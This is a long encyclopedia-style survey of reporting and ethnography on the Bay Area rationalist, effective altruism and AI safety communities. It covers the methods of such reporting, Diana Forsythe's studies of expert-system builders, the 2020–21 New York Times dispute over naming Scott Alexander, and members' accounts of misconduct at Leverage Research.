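# Ethnographic and Investigative Reporting on the Bay Area's AI Safety and Rationalist Communities

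## The community, and two ways of reporting on it

Several overlapping groups in the San Francisco Bay Area worry about advanced artificial intelligence, study it or build it, and some of their members do all three. Since about 2012, journalists, anthropologists and members have gone to the groups' workshops, parties, shared houses and offices and written about what they saw. Most wanted to know how such a small community gained so much influence over AI, and whether its habits and beliefs affect how AI develops.

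### The people and their institutions

The rationalists are a community that formed around two blogs, LessWrong and Slate Star Codex, and are unrelated to the rationalist school in philosophy. They try to reason better by attending closely to probability and known biases in judgement, and they have long considered AI a grave danger. Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. It developed in the 2000s around philosophers such as Peter Singer, Toby Ord and William MacAskill. Its followers donate to and build careers in global health, animal welfare and reducing risks to humanity's future, and EA donors have funded much of the research on AI risk.

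Outsiders often treat rationalists and effective altruists (EA) as one group. Noah Smith, an economics blogger, objected to this in his newsletter Noahpinion after a White House memo blamed EA for AI pessimism. He traces the rationalists to the Extropians, a circle of futurists in the 1990s, and describes EA as a largely separate movement that joined the AI discussion after its basic ideas were established. Surveys only partly support him. In 2014, 31 per cent of effective altruists in one survey had first heard of the movement through LessWrong; by 2020 the figure was 8.2 per cent. In 2016, about a fifth of the LessWrong users who answered a survey called themselves effective altruists. So the groups were probably closer at the start than Smith suggests, and EA later found most of its recruits elsewhere.

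The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders, organisers and activists who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. Many are rationalists or effective altruists, but many others are not. Some want governments to halt the development of smarter-than-human systems, while others build such systems and try to make them safe. Hostile commentators use "doomer" for anyone who thinks catastrophe is likely. A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparable. An accelerationist (or "e/acc") holds that AI and other technology should advance as fast as possible.

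Employees of the AI companies are a looser category. Some came up through rationalist or EA circles, and others took a well-paid job in machine learning. According to *Searching for God in Silicon Valley*, an essay in The Free Press, people at Bay Area parties joke that AI researchers are "building God", though nobody the writer had met meant it literally. The essay describes AI workers as less religious than other Americans and absorbed in their work, and some as exhausted or afraid of what they are making. Like much of the writing on this subject, it is one writer's impression of their acquaintances.

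Six institutions come up again and again:

- LessWrong, the online forum that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009.
- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that Yudkowsky started in 2000, under another name, to speed AI up. He soon came to fear the result, and MIRI now campaigns for an international halt.
- The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a spin-off from MIRI that has taught reasoning techniques at residential workshops since 2012.
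- Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley that serves as the rationalists' conference centre and meeting place, and the subject of a New York Times report in 2025.
- OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, which began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory.
- Anthropic, a San Francisco company that former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 and that makes the Claude models.

### Four eras of San Francisco tech

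Smith has lived in the Bay Area on and off for a quarter century and has never worked in the tech industry. On Noahpinion, he divides the city's tech culture since 2001 into a Rebel Era (2001–2012), a Corporate Era (2012–2019), an Interregnum (2020–2022) and an AI Era (2022 to the present).

In the Rebel Era the money was on the Peninsula, the suburbs south of San Francisco around Stanford University. Programmers who chose the city instead tended to be bohemians who went to warehouse parties in Oakland and believed the internet would free people from authority. MIRI and LessWrong both existed by the end of this period, but the rationalists were marginal even among the city's programmers. Smith says those programmers looked instead to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a group that campaigns for freedom of information online.

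Smith had described the later years in *AI Techies!*, an early 2023 post on Noahpinion. Between Facebook's stock-market debut in 2012 and the crash of 2022, venture capital turned start-ups from passion projects into big business, and ambitious Ivy League graduates came west. CFAR and OpenAI date from this boom. In 2020 and 2021 the money went to cryptocurrency, and the AI people, who had thought their time had come, wondered whether they had picked the wrong field. Anthropic's founders started the company during those years. The crypto crash and the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 opened the AI Era, and the nonprofit that runs LessWrong began acquiring the Lighthaven site around the same time.

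People then rushed into shared "hacker houses" in a few central neighbourhoods that newcomers nicknamed Cerebral Valley. Fortune (2023) reported that layoffs at Google's parent company and Meta had left many skilled workers looking for jobs, and that the long hours of AI start-ups made the houses popular places to gather. In San Jose Inside's *Silicon Valley’s ‘Hard Tech’ Tilts Towards San Francisco*, the venture capitalist Sheel Mohnot said the years of easily built, quickly profitable consumer software felt over.

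Smith put the new scene at perhaps a few thousand people, "even by the most expansive definition". He went to a costume party where guests could enter a "Church of GPT" and talk to a chatbot playing a sarcastic god. He noticed that people drank and took drugs less than the previous generation had, and mixed less with artists and the rest of the city. He heard of one house that had tried and failed to admit only AI researchers or founders who had already sold a company. He listed standard beliefs, including that AI will replace most jobs and that a malign AI is a real worry. On Noahpinion he argued that these ideas, true or false, give the people who hold them a sense of purpose and importance.

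Arguments of that kind are common in writing about this community. An observer at a party can see what a belief does for the people who hold it, but can't tell from that whether AI is dangerous.

Accounts of parties also vary a lot in quality as evidence. In The Irish Times' *‘Nobody ate, nobody drank’* (2026), a chef who had catered a large party for an AI company recalled guests in their early twenties who barely talked to one another and left most of the food. The contrast with Smith's costume party three years earlier is weak evidence that the culture has gone quiet, because Smith was himself at a house party among friends, while the chef's story is a second-hand account of a corporate event. The same article also reports that rents rose 22 per cent in a year, which readers can check.

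### Two methods

Ethnography is the study of a group by spending a long time among its members, and the word also refers to the resulting written account. Its main technique is participant observation, in which the researcher takes part in the group's life while recording what people say and do. The anthropologist Laura Nader (2011) insists that ethnographers always work from some theory of what matters, so their accounts are never mere description. She also asks whether an ethnographer records what people say they do, how the observer sees them living, or how they would like the observer to know them. One purpose of long fieldwork is to tell these apart.

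Investigative journalism aims to establish facts of public importance, often ones that someone would prefer to keep secret. Much of the reporting on the Bay Area communities is closer to the magazine feature, in which a writer visits a place, interviews people and describes what they find, but both kinds of reporter follow roughly the same rules.

| | Ethnographer | Reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the field | Often a year or more | Days to months |
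| Consent | An ethics board reviews the study; participants agree to take part and may withdraw | The reporter says who they are; whoever then talks is on the record unless both sides agree otherwise |
| Anonymity | The normal case, with invented names and altered details | An exception that needs a reason; an editor usually knows the name |
| Checking | Repeated observation and interviews, then review of the argument by other scholars | Documents and second sources; at some magazines a separate fact-checker calls the people in the story |
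| Right of reply | No fixed duty, though some researchers show drafts to participants | The reporter puts allegations to their subject before publication and includes the answer |
| What counts as a finding | A pattern in how the group lives or thinks, with an explanation | An event or fact that the reporter can prove |

The difference over consent is partly legal. In the United States, federal rules on research with human subjects bind most universities but explicitly exclude journalism. A reporter can therefore publish something against the wishes of the person who said it, and investigative reporters often have to.

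Reporters and sources do make narrower agreements. "Off the record" means that the reporter will not publish what the source says. Some writers feel free to confirm the information with a second person, while others regard that as a breach. The Chatham House Rule, named after a foreign-policy institute in London, is looser. People at a meeting may use what they heard, but they may not reveal the speaker's identity or affiliation, or who else was there. AI conferences and private dinners often use one of these two rules, and guests sometimes confuse them.

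### One dinner, two accounts

Suppose six people are eating at a shared house in Berkeley. An engineer at an AI lab mentions that she has stopped paying into her retirement account because she expects AI to remake the economy long before she is sixty. Another guest laughs and says half her team has done the same.

A magazine reporter at the table has told everyone why she is there, so she could use the remark as it stands. She calls the engineer the next day anyway, because people speak less carefully at dinner. The engineer agrees to appear as "an engineer at a large AI lab". A fact-checker later asks the engineer when the payments stopped and whether she has a statement that shows it. The line about half the team is harder to check because it concerns people who weren't there. The reporter finds some of them, presents the line as a guest's joke, or cuts it. If the article criticises the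 lab, she asks the lab for comment. The scene appears six weeks later, quite possibly as the opening paragraph.

If the host had announced the Chatham House Rule, the reporter could still publish the remark, but could not name the engineer or her lab, or say who else had been at the table. The reporter could not publish it at all if everyone had agreed to speak off the record.

An anthropologist at the same table has had the household's consent for months, but the engineer is only visiting, so he asks for hers before he uses anything. He writes nothing down during the meal. That night he types up several pages, including who laughed and who went quiet. Over the following year he hears a dozen similar remarks about pensions, mortgages and children. In an interview the engineer tells him that she did stop saving for retirement, then started again when her employer offered to match her contributions.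 The reporter would have to correct the anecdote and might drop it, but the anthropologist finds this the interesting part, because it suggests that people talk about retirement to show how seriously they take the coming of powerful AI, whatever they do with their salaries. He publishes two years later, calls her "Maya" and moves the house to another street.

A reporter risks letting one vivid remark represent thousands of people. The anthropologist's readers cannot find Maya, so they have to trust that the pattern is real. The book also describes an industry that has changed since the fieldwork ended.

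### Studying up

Anthropologists built their methods among villagers, colonised peoples and the poor, who could seldom refuse to be studied. In a 1972 essay, *Up the Anthropologist*, Nader asked what the discipline would learn from studying the colonisers and the affluent. She used the term "studying up" for research on people with more power than the researcher. One of her reasons was scientific, because research on poverty that covers only the poor leaves out the banks, landlords and officials who help to produce it. Another was democratic, since citizens need to know how the institutions that govern their lives work.

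Nader acknowledged that powerful people are hard to study because they are busy, don't want observers and can say no. She advised anthropologists to stop treating participant observation as the only respectable method and to use interviews, public documents and whatever else they could get, which is rather like how a reporter works.

Reporting on the Bay Area requires both approaches. A researcher may be able to move into a group house, but a company with trade secrets limits access through its press office and confidentiality agreements. Anonymity is also awkward, because it can shield an executive from public scrutiny as well as protect a junior engineer from her employer.

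*Can A.I. replace "all the writers"?* recounts a few days that the journalist Anand Giridharadas spent in 2016 at Stanford's AI laboratory, which he described as normally closed to outsiders. He took notes while researchers and venture capitalists discussed how software might replace writers. The piece didn't fit the book he was working on, and he published it only ten years later. It records one revealing conversation, but he wasn't there long enough to learn whether people in the building usually talked that way.

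### Diana Forsythe among the AI builders

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe had stayed far longer. From the later 1980s she spent years in American laboratories that built expert systems, then the leading commercial form of AI. These programs store a specialist's knowledge, usually as explicit rules, and apply it to new cases. The people who interviewed the specialists and wrote the rules called themselves knowledge engineers. Forsythe sat in on their meetings, interviewed them and compared what they told her with what she saw. She died in 1997, and colleagues who feared that her papers would be lost persuaded Stanford University Press to publish them in 2001.

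In *Studying Those Who Study Us*, Forsythe asked what the designers of these systems assumed about users and about knowledge. When she asked the engineers to describe their work, they talked about solving problems and writing code but left out the meetings, correspondence and laboratory upkeep that took up much of the day she observed. Forsythe called these omissions "deletions", and she thought the engineers made the same ones in their programs. They treated knowledge as explicit, something an expert could state in an interview. Anthropologists think that much of what people know is tacit and depends on the setting and on other people.

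This gave her an explanation for why expert systems performed well inside their speciality but failed abruptly just outside it, which engineers called falling off the "knowledge cliff". The builders saw the problem as technical, but Forsythe argued that it was also cultural, because the systems lacked everyday knowledge that the builders had not counted as knowledge.

In *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, a student essay at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Roy objects that she focused too narrowly on the knowledge engineers. Any scheme for representing knowledge in a machine commits its user to some view of what exists and how to reason about it. On this reading, the thin idea of knowledge came at least as much from the tools as from the culture of the people using them.

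Forsythe's work on migraine is less open to that objection. She joined a three-year project to build a program that would explain the condition to patients, and the team watched consultations and interviewed sufferers and doctors. In *Using ethnography to build a working system*, Forsythe (1992) reported that the first year's evidence on what patients wanted to know cast doubt on some of the project's founding assumptions. Those assumptions were about people and had not been dictated by any programming tool. In a later chapter of her book, she concluded that the program still reflected the doctors' view of what patients ought to know. The Ferguson Report, a health newsletter, told clinicians and designers of medical software to buy the book and go straight to that chapter.

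Forsythe was also a member of the migraine project team whose assumptions she was questioning. This is common for anyone who studies up, since the people under study may be colleagues or employers, and they can read and dispute the results. Forsythe's collection includes a critical response to her account of the engineers by the technology scholar James Fleck, followed by her reply.

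## Visiting reporters and the dispute over a blogger's name, 2012 to 2021

Forsythe had spent years in AI laboratories. The first reporters to visit the rationalists stayed for days, but some of them took part as she had. The Center for Applied Rationality held about 60 workshops between 2012 and early 2020, and a writer could take the classes, stay at the venue and go to the closing party like any other participant. Members talked freely to these visitors. Relations with reporters got much worse in 2020, when The New York Times planned to print the surname of a popular rationalist blogger in an article about his blog.

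### Sam Frank in Berkeley, 2013

Sam Frank reported on MIRI and CFAR for Harper's in *Come With Us If You Want to Live* (2015). Frank was a democratic socialist whom police had arrested during the Occupy Wall Street protests of 2011. He later became absorbed in the lectures of the libertarian investor Peter Thiel, which repelled him and which he wanted to refute. In June 2013, at a futurist congress in New York, a friend of Yudkowsky's who had founded a medical start-up cornered Frank and explained his plan to save the world. A month later Frank flew to California, interviewed Yudkowsky at MIRI's office and joined a long-weekend CFAR workshop at a Berkeley inn.

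Yudkowsky was easy to interview. Frank wore a T-shirt printed with a summary of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Yudkowsky asked whether the shirt reflected Frank's abilities, then talked for eight minutes about probability and game theory. As they were leaving the room, he suggested that Frank turn the recorder back on so he could add that his community was continuing the Enlightenment.

The workshop ran for about six hours a day, and conversation continued late into the night. Participants learned to train habits and to trace each goal back to its underlying motive. Most were in their twenties, many were programmers or mathematicians, and men outnumbered women about three to one. One graduate student told Frank that part of his brain dismissed AI risk as "crazy talk", yet he gave humanity only a 30 per cent chance of getting through another century without an intelligence explosion.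 He was attending because he wanted to stop procrastinating. A CFAR founder wept during the closing speech, grateful to be living at a time when people could learn these techniques. Frank liked the participants' interest in testable ideas and their joy at meeting one another, but he found the place insular and "witheringly focused on productivity".

Frank explained the case for AI risk accurately. An AI that could rewrite its own code might quickly become far more intelligent than people, and it could be dangerous without hating anyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which uses our atoms to make them. Frank added that AI researchers did not agree that such an intelligence explosion was possible, or that a team of rationalists was the best defence against it. He attributed MIRI's support as much to Yudkowsky's rhetoric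 as to technical skill. The article's subtitle calls its subjects "apocalyptic libertarians", and the article presents AI risk as one of several odd beliefs held by people who had given up on democratic politics.

Frank also cited a 2013 survey of 1,636 LessWrong readers. Their average age was 27, and 89 per cent were men. They put unfriendly AI third among the things most likely to kill at least nine-tenths of humanity before 2100, after an engineered pandemic and environmental collapse. Forty of them, or about 2.4 per cent, called themselves reactionaries, a label that covered monarchists and what Frank called scientific racists. Later reporters disagreed about how important this minority was.

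With hindsight, the most interesting person at the workshop may have been one of Frank's roommates, a Google scientist who worked on neural networks, the technique behind ChatGPT. He regarded the weekend as tourism and wondered aloud whether effective, rational people would really be there. Frank gave him only a few lines, but wrote several pages about Vitalik Buterin, the young inventor of the Ethereum blockchain, which Frank hoped might let groups like Occupy organise themselves without leaders. Buterin became important and later gave money to organisations connected with the rationalists. In 2013, though, an outsider had little reason to think that neural networks would matter more to the rationalists' predictions than the people making those predictions. MIRI's annual revenue had only just passed $1 million. Elon Musk, whose worried tweet about AI Frank quoted, helped found OpenAI at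 the end of the year the article came out.

In January 2014 Frank took a friend to a self-improvement day for start-up founders and futurists in a Silicon Valley mansion. She told him that someone there had proposed that employers hire prostitutes for mathematicians, to save them time in bars. When she pointed out that some mathematicians are women, she was told that the women could be the prostitutes. This is the friend's account of one conversation, and the gathering included people from well outside the rationalist community. Frank presented the episode as dark comedy, but it reads differently now that reporters have made the treatment of women a subject in itself.

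### Kahn's workshop and Chivers's book

Jennifer Kahn went to a CFAR workshop for The New York Times Magazine, which published her article, *The Happiness Code*, in January 2016. She tried the techniques on her own habits and found them useful, but she disliked the groupthink, the jargon and the lack of privacy. The article presented CFAR mainly as an unusual self-improvement course, with AI risk in the background.

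In *“The Happiness Code”—New York Times on CFAR*, a LessWrong discussion of the article, one member celebrated the publicity, and the person who posted it called it mostly quite positive but noticed some eye-rolling about MIRI, polyamory and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them). One commenter thought this fair, while another complained that some of the Yudkowsky quotations dated from 2001 or earlier. One had read the comments on the newspaper's site, where people objected to the price and compared the workshop to est, an expensive and intense self-help programme of the 1970s. This commenter wondered whether a series of one-day workshops might work better. There was also a call for CFAR to publish its success rates and say how many customers had asked for their money back. CFAR did run a randomised trial with about 50 people, which found lower neuroticism and more confidence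 among those who had attended, but the evidence was weak because it came from surveys of the participants and people close to them.

In December 2016 CFAR announced that it would concentrate on people working to reduce the risk from AI. Its connection to that work had looked eccentric in January.

Tom Chivers, a British science writer, took the belief more seriously than either American had. For *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019), the first book about the rationalists, he interviewed many leading members in person, in the Bay Area and elsewhere. The title comes from Yudkowsky, who wrote that the AI does not hate you, but you are made of atoms it can use for something else. In a passage that the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2019) reprinted, Chivers wrote that the rationalists had made AI risk a subject for "sensible, grown-up people". He thought there was a small but real chance that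 posterity would credit Yudkowsky, Bostrom and a few internet forums with saving the world.

Reviewers close to the community liked the book. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in a *Book Review* on his blog, called it a triumph. A self-described insider, in a LessWrong *Book review*, called it a sympathetic portrait by a "quasi-outsider" and praised its explanation of AI risk. A reviewer on dw2blog found it friendly, fair-minded and occasionally critical. These reviews are good evidence that members recognised themselves in the book, but much weaker evidence that it described them accurately, since the reviewers already knew or liked the people in it.

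Access had narrowed since Frank's visit. According to Aaronson, Yudkowsky apparently agreed only to answer technical questions from Chivers, and only by Skype.

### Alexander deletes his blog

Slate Star Codex had run since 2013. Its author, a Bay Area psychiatrist, wrote under his first and middle names, Scott Alexander. He reviewed books and medical research and wrote about politics and AI. He has since published satirical stories about Bay Area parties. In March 2020 he reviewed the studies on face masks and concluded that masks probably helped, contrary to official American advice at the time.

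That June, Cade Metz, a technology reporter at The New York Times, spoke to Alexander about a profile of the blog. In the post that replaced the blog, Alexander (2020) wrote that Metz had told him the piece would be mostly positive, about how the blog was an interesting gathering place for tech people and had been ahead of the curve on the coronavirus. Metz had also found out Alexander's surname and meant to print it. Chivers had spoken to Metz too, and wrote in UnHerd (2021) that he had reassured Alexander and the rationalists about the article. Another member of the community said that Metz had contacted him on 1 June with questions about its overlap with Silicon Valley. If so, Metz was interested in the blog's powerful readers before any quarrel began.

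Late on Monday 22 June, Alexander took down all 1,557 posts and published his explanation, which more than half a million people read. The Times said it did not comment on what it might publish, and that it aimed to give readers accurate and relevant information about influential people. By one account, nobody at the paper had started writing the article. The Daily Beast's *The Latest Squabble Inside The New York Times* reported that Times employees disagreed about naming him.

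Gideon Lewis-Kraus published a long account in The New Yorker on 9 July. The economist David Friedman, a reader of the blog, noted in *New Yorker Article on the Slate Star Codex Controversy* that Lewis-Kraus mostly criticised the overreaction of some people in Silicon Valley. Friedman thought the article perceptive and reasonably fair, and pointed out that it didn't print the surname.

Lewis-Kraus was more critical of the people and ideas the community tolerated. He wrote that the rationalists had "given safe harbor to some genuinely egregious ideas", including scientific racism and neoreaction, a movement that rejects democracy. He explained that they believed people should hear vile ideas and refute them, because an idea that nobody may discuss gains the appeal of forbidden knowledge. He saw members' pride in arguing politely with people whom others shunned as part of how they defined themselves.

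Alexander could claim to have practised this policy in 2013, when he published a long rebuttal of neoreaction, though some readers probably first learned about the movement from it. Members also make exceptions for "information hazards", ideas they think people should keep quiet because spreading them could do harm. So the disagreement with Lewis-Kraus is partly about which ideas are dangerous. A reporter can show that racists took part in the discussions, but it would take a different kind of study to find out whether the discussions changed their minds or won them converts.

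In a September update on Slate Star Codex, Alexander wrote that he had heard nothing from the Times, although the paper had asked an acquaintance of his for another interview. People had begun posting his name on Twitter to harass him. He was leaving his job by agreement with his employer and negotiating with Substack, a newsletter company. On 21 January 2021 he opened a new blog there and signed the first post Scott Siskind.

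### The argument over the name

That first post, Astral Codex Ten's *Still Alive*, gives both sides of the argument. Journalists who wrote to Alexander to explain their profession had made the case for naming him. They said that reporting means publishing things people would rather keep to themselves, and that reporters have always tried to unmask figures such as Satoshi Nakamoto, the inventor of Bitcoin. They added that a blogger with readers like the investor Paul Graham was no longer a private person. The name was also barely secret. Alexander had once blogged under it and had used it on published papers. A New Statesman writer (2020) found it in about half an hour and thought many people would need less than five minutes.

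Alexander objected that psychiatrists try to remain blank slates to their patients, who may project a distant father or an abusive partner onto them. He said a patient who could read his thoughts every day would have too personal a relationship with him. In the early 2010s, an interviewer for a psychiatry post had found a blog under his real name and questioned whether he was responsible enough for the work. He got no training place that year, so he deleted the blog and began again under the pseudonym. He had also received death threats, and he worried about "swatting", in which someone makes a false emergency call to send armed police to a victim's home.

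Alexander didn't want a patient or employer who searched for his surname to find the blog straight away, as they would have after a Times profile. His name was already easy to find, but that matters less than it seems because he wasn't trying to hide from determined enemies, some of whom had already found him.

The title of his deletion post had accused the paper of threatening his safety. Seven months later, in *Still Alive*, he conceded that the threats weren't especially credible, that he could have found another job and that anonymity mainly let him feel "safe and comfortable". He felt bad about having recruited thousands of supporters on what might look like false pretences. But he rejected the idea that he had to prove serious harm. He argued that people start with a right to a pseudonym and that a newspaper needs a public interest in the name itself to override it, whereas journalists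 generally start from the opposite presumption.

The Times didn't apply its own rule consistently. It had recently profiled a left-wing podcast and let one host appear under his pseudonym. *The New York Times's Inconsistent Standards Drove Slate Star Codex To Self-Cancel*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, argued that "doxxing" was a fair word for publishing private information that a story didn't need. Four Times journalists wrote to Alexander to explain the paper's standards, and he said they gave him four different explanations.

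Alexander's supporters often compared him to NightJack, the pseudonym of an English police officer whose blog won the Orwell Prize. The Times of London, which is unrelated to The New York Times, exposed NightJack after someone at the paper got into his email. A New Statesman writer thought the comparison was weak, because NightJack could only reveal what police work was like anonymously, while Alexander could have written most of his posts in another profession. Nor had anyone suggested that The New York Times broke the law to find Alexander's name. The writer still didn't see how his surname was important enough to justify the possible damage, but wanted more than Alexander's word on how bad the damage would be.

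The New Yorker article is probably the best evidence that the Times could have held Alexander to account for what he wrote without printing his surname. Lewis-Kraus wrote about the blog's influence, its powerful readers and its worst associations without using it. Alexander did not object to a reporter describing him as a psychiatrist in his thirties in Oakland, or checking that this was true.

### What the Times printed

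Metz's article, *Silicon Valley's Safe Space*, came out on 13 February 2021, three weeks after Alexander made his name public. It presented the blog as a place where influential tech people encountered ideas that were unwelcome elsewhere. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Metz that the people "inventing the future" read it. In *Statement on New York Times Article*, Alexander replied to four of Metz's claims and said the article used true statements to create false impressions.

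His best example concerns Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*. The Times wrote that Alexander had "aligned himself" with Murray in one post, and added in the same sentence that Murray had proposed a link between race and IQ. In the next sentence, it wrote that Alexander had pointed out in another post that Murray believes Black people are genetically less intelligent. Most readers would conclude that Alexander shared that belief.

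The passage on Murray that Alexander reproduced is about class and doesn't mention race. In it, Alexander wrote that he and Murray both doubted that a 55-year-old truck driver from Kentucky could learn to code, and both favoured a guaranteed basic income. The charge of guilt by association therefore holds here, even though each statement is defensible when read alone.

Alexander's defence is also incomplete. He described the view he shared with Murray as unrelated to the offensive ones, but in the same passage he wrote that neither of them would attribute *all* class differences to heredity, which implies that both attributed some of them to it. That is much closer to the subject of *The Bell Curve* than a basic income is. The passage still doesn't show what he thought about race, and the Times needed a post in which he stated his view on it.

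The article's line about feminists is easier to defend. The Times wrote that he had compared "some feminists" to Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. He did make the comparison in 2014, and "some" limits the claim. But he said he had meant a particular group whom he accused of bullying people until they were suicidal. By 2017 he had also crossed out the sentence and asked readers to stop quoting it out of context. The Times could still use the comparison, but it should probably have mentioned the retraction.

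The article also linked Alexander to Thiel and other right-wing figures. Alexander said he had met Thiel once, at a party, and exchanged about two sentences with him. He had never met the others in person, and he had written 30,000 words against one of them. Such slight contact is almost no evidence of his politics, and he said he had voted for Joe Biden. The blog's readership is a separate matter, because a newspaper can reasonably report on what powerful people read.

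Noah Smith argued in *Silicon Valley isn't full of fascists* that if the psychiatrist's blog had been quietly passing right-wing ideas to tech leaders, the effect had yet to appear, since they had supported the Black Lives Matter protests and banned Donald Trump from their platforms. This was a reasonable reading of early 2021. Some of the industry's best-known figures backed Trump in 2024, but nothing about that shift suggests that the blog caused it.

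Other commentators fit less neatly into the two camps. Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says* accused the paper of misinforming its readers. Matthew Yglesias, in *In defense of interesting writing on controversial topics*, thought the article was terrible but also found some of the blog's defenders overheated. *Weekend reading*, in the start-up newsletter Newcomer, agreed with both Yglesias and Smith but saw less conflict between their views and the Times article than they did. The Scholar's Stage's *The Framers and the Framed* gave the most useful account of why the argument made no progress. It argued that people were debating at least half a dozen questions at once, and that some participants had an interest in conflating those questions. For example, someone could think it wrong to threaten to name Alexander and still think the article accurate, or the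 reverse.

Alexander believed that the Times had misrepresented him to punish him for his protest. His evidence was that unnamed people "in the know" had warned him it would happen. Only a few weeks earlier, he had written in *Still Alive* that the paper might have had an innocent reason for starting to interview people who disliked him after he deleted the blog. Reporters often talk to friendly sources first and critics later, he wrote, or start to wonder what a person is hiding when he suddenly deletes everything. Retaliation is possible, but the article reads much as it would if Metz had simply looked for the blog's critics and believed them.

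### Pressure on the newspaper

The Times, in turn, complained that the blog's readers tried to bully it. Alexander deleted the blog after giving the paper less than a day or so to promise not to name him. He later apologised for what he said must have felt like a bizarre ultimatum. He had asked readers to email the paper's technology editor and to be polite. He estimated that hundreds to thousands of emails reached her personal work inbox, and he apologised for that too.

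Supporters of the blogger Scott Alexander also organised on their own. Ben Pace and Rob Bensinger of the rationalist community helped create *dontdoxscottalexander.com*, a petition asking the Times not to reveal his real name in its planned article. About 7,500 people eventually signed it, including the psychologist Steven Pinker. Zvi Mowshowitz, a well-known rationalist blogger, published the letter he had sent to the technology editor, and a reader posted his own letter below it. Many people cancelled their subscriptions. Poynter (2020), a journalism institute, treated the hashtag #BoycottNYT as one episode in a wider conflict between tech and the media over values. Several tech figures called on people to refuse all interviews with the Times.

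Most of this pressure was over the blogger's name. The petitioners didn't ask the Times to drop the article, let them check it or leave out criticism, and signing a petition or cancelling a subscription is an ordinary way to complain to a newspaper. A campaign to deny the paper interviews goes further, because it aims to make reporting on a whole industry harder. Abuse of individual reporters also goes further. According to The Verge's *Go read this New York Times report on SlateStarCodex and Silicon Valley*, Metz said that angry fans of the blog had harassed him and his editor online. Alexander had repeatedly asked people not to do that.

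Members also argued on LessWrong about their own conduct. Some pointed out that a community that prides itself on charity towards opponents had immediately assumed the Times was evil or selfish. Others replied that the paper had given no reason beyond a policy it didn't follow, and that it was far too powerful for a boycott to do it much harm. One commenter suggested spreading false surnames to bury the real one. Another compared the press to the AI in Chivers's title, saying it neither loved nor hated you but could use you for stories. If the aim was to control the coverage, it failed, because the affair led several national publications to write about Alexander, made his name easier to find and probably encouraged Metz to look for critics.

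### Did members stop talking to reporters?

Aaronson's posts are the clearest record of one person changing his mind. When the blog disappeared, he wrote in *Pseudonymity as a trivial concession to genius* that he had known and trusted Metz from his reporting on quantum computing. After the article came out in February 2021, he criticised it but said he would keep talking to journalists, including Metz. Within days, in *On standing up sans backbone*, he took back that commitment. Chivers had vouched for the article beforehand, so he had more reason than most to feel let down. In UnHerd, he complained about journalism written to draw cheers and boos when it should persuade. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum later used an imaginary Times investigation, built from rumours and hostile witnesses, as an example of reporting that readers would immediately recognise as unfair.

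Some members were already cautious with reporters, though. Yudkowsky had limited Chivers to technical questions. The member whom Metz contacted on 1 June 2020, three weeks before the deletion, offered to answer by email but not by phone, and heard nothing more. The affair probably made the better-known members more cautious and spread that caution to people who had never dealt with a reporter. Nobody surveyed them before and after, so the size of the effect is unknown.

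Not everyone refused to talk. In March 2024 a member who writes as ZMD met Metz, questioned him critically about the 2021 article and published an edited transcript, *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*. The two met again in August 2025, after Metz wrote about Lighthaven. In *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*, ZMD described their terms as "on the record in both directions".

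## Members' accounts and investigations of misconduct, 2021 to 2023

In October 2021, eight months after the New York Times article, two former insiders published accounts that were much more critical of the community. Zoe Curzi wrote more than eight thousand words on Medium about her time at Leverage Research, an Oakland organisation that had broken up two years earlier. Within days, Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, posted on LessWrong about MIRI and CFAR. Both pieces were personal essays, so most of the checking happened in public after publication, as other members confirmed or disputed the accounts.

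### Zoe Curzi on Leverage Research

The philosopher Geoff Anders founded Leverage in 2011. He thought the world's worst problems persisted because people understood human behaviour too poorly to solve them. The software billionaire Jaan Tallinn gave him $100,000, and Peter Thiel gave hundreds of thousands more. Many of the staff lived in a four-storey building beside Lake Merritt, where they spent hours tracing one another's habits back to the beliefs behind them. Rationalists call this "debugging". Some of the staff hoped to become as effective as Elon Musk.

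Leverage later added bodywork, a form of therapeutic touch. By 2018, some staff believed that people could infect one another with harmful mental contents, which a few called demons. Curzi wrote that she spent many months in near-constant terror of mental invasion. She prayed for hours most nights to get rid of what she thought colleagues had passed to her, and she reported symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

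Curzi's description of who had power over whom is more useful for comparing Leverage with other places than her account of demons, which got most of the attention. She said that trainers did intimate psychological work on people they lived with or whose funding they decided, and that juniors never did this work on their seniors. She also said that people who left signed an unofficial agreement not to speak badly of the organisation.

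In the LessWrong thread *Zoe Curzi’s Experience with Leverage Research*, a commenter who had spent a couple of months at Leverage in 2014 wrote that much of Curzi's account was true and the rest fitted what they had seen. They remembered 80-hour weeks and a plan to take over the world, but no secrecy agreement and no talk of demons. This doesn't contradict Curzi, because the talk of demons began years later. The commenter had criticised Leverage anonymously in 2018. When they began commenting openly, they immediately received an email saying that Anders had already guessed who they were.

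*The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0* (Laurenson, 2026) is the fullest check on Curzi's account, which came out five years earlier. Laurenson interviewed Anders and many of his former staff, and professional fact-checkers reviewed the article. Her sources described a meeting in July 2018 where staff listed what they had seen after bodywork sessions, including panic attacks, paralysis and rashes. The employee who called the meeting wanted to slow the research down. She says Anders rebuked her for making colleagues less willing to experiment, while he says he thought she and her friends were trying to monopolise bodywork. Anders also acknowledged a secret romance with a colleague that year, which he called "the worst thing I've done". An employee he was already seeing discovered it.

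Former colleagues supported Curzi but disputed some of her details. She had written that staff held séances. Several colleagues agreed that they had used the word but said she had misrepresented the activity. She also believed that at least one person had suffered a breakdown. Laurenson found the person Curzi most likely meant, who denied it, and that person's boss remembered them working normally. Nobody has claimed that a professional diagnosed psychosis in anyone at Leverage, but this is only weak evidence that nobody had it, because staff tended to handle one another's crises themselves.

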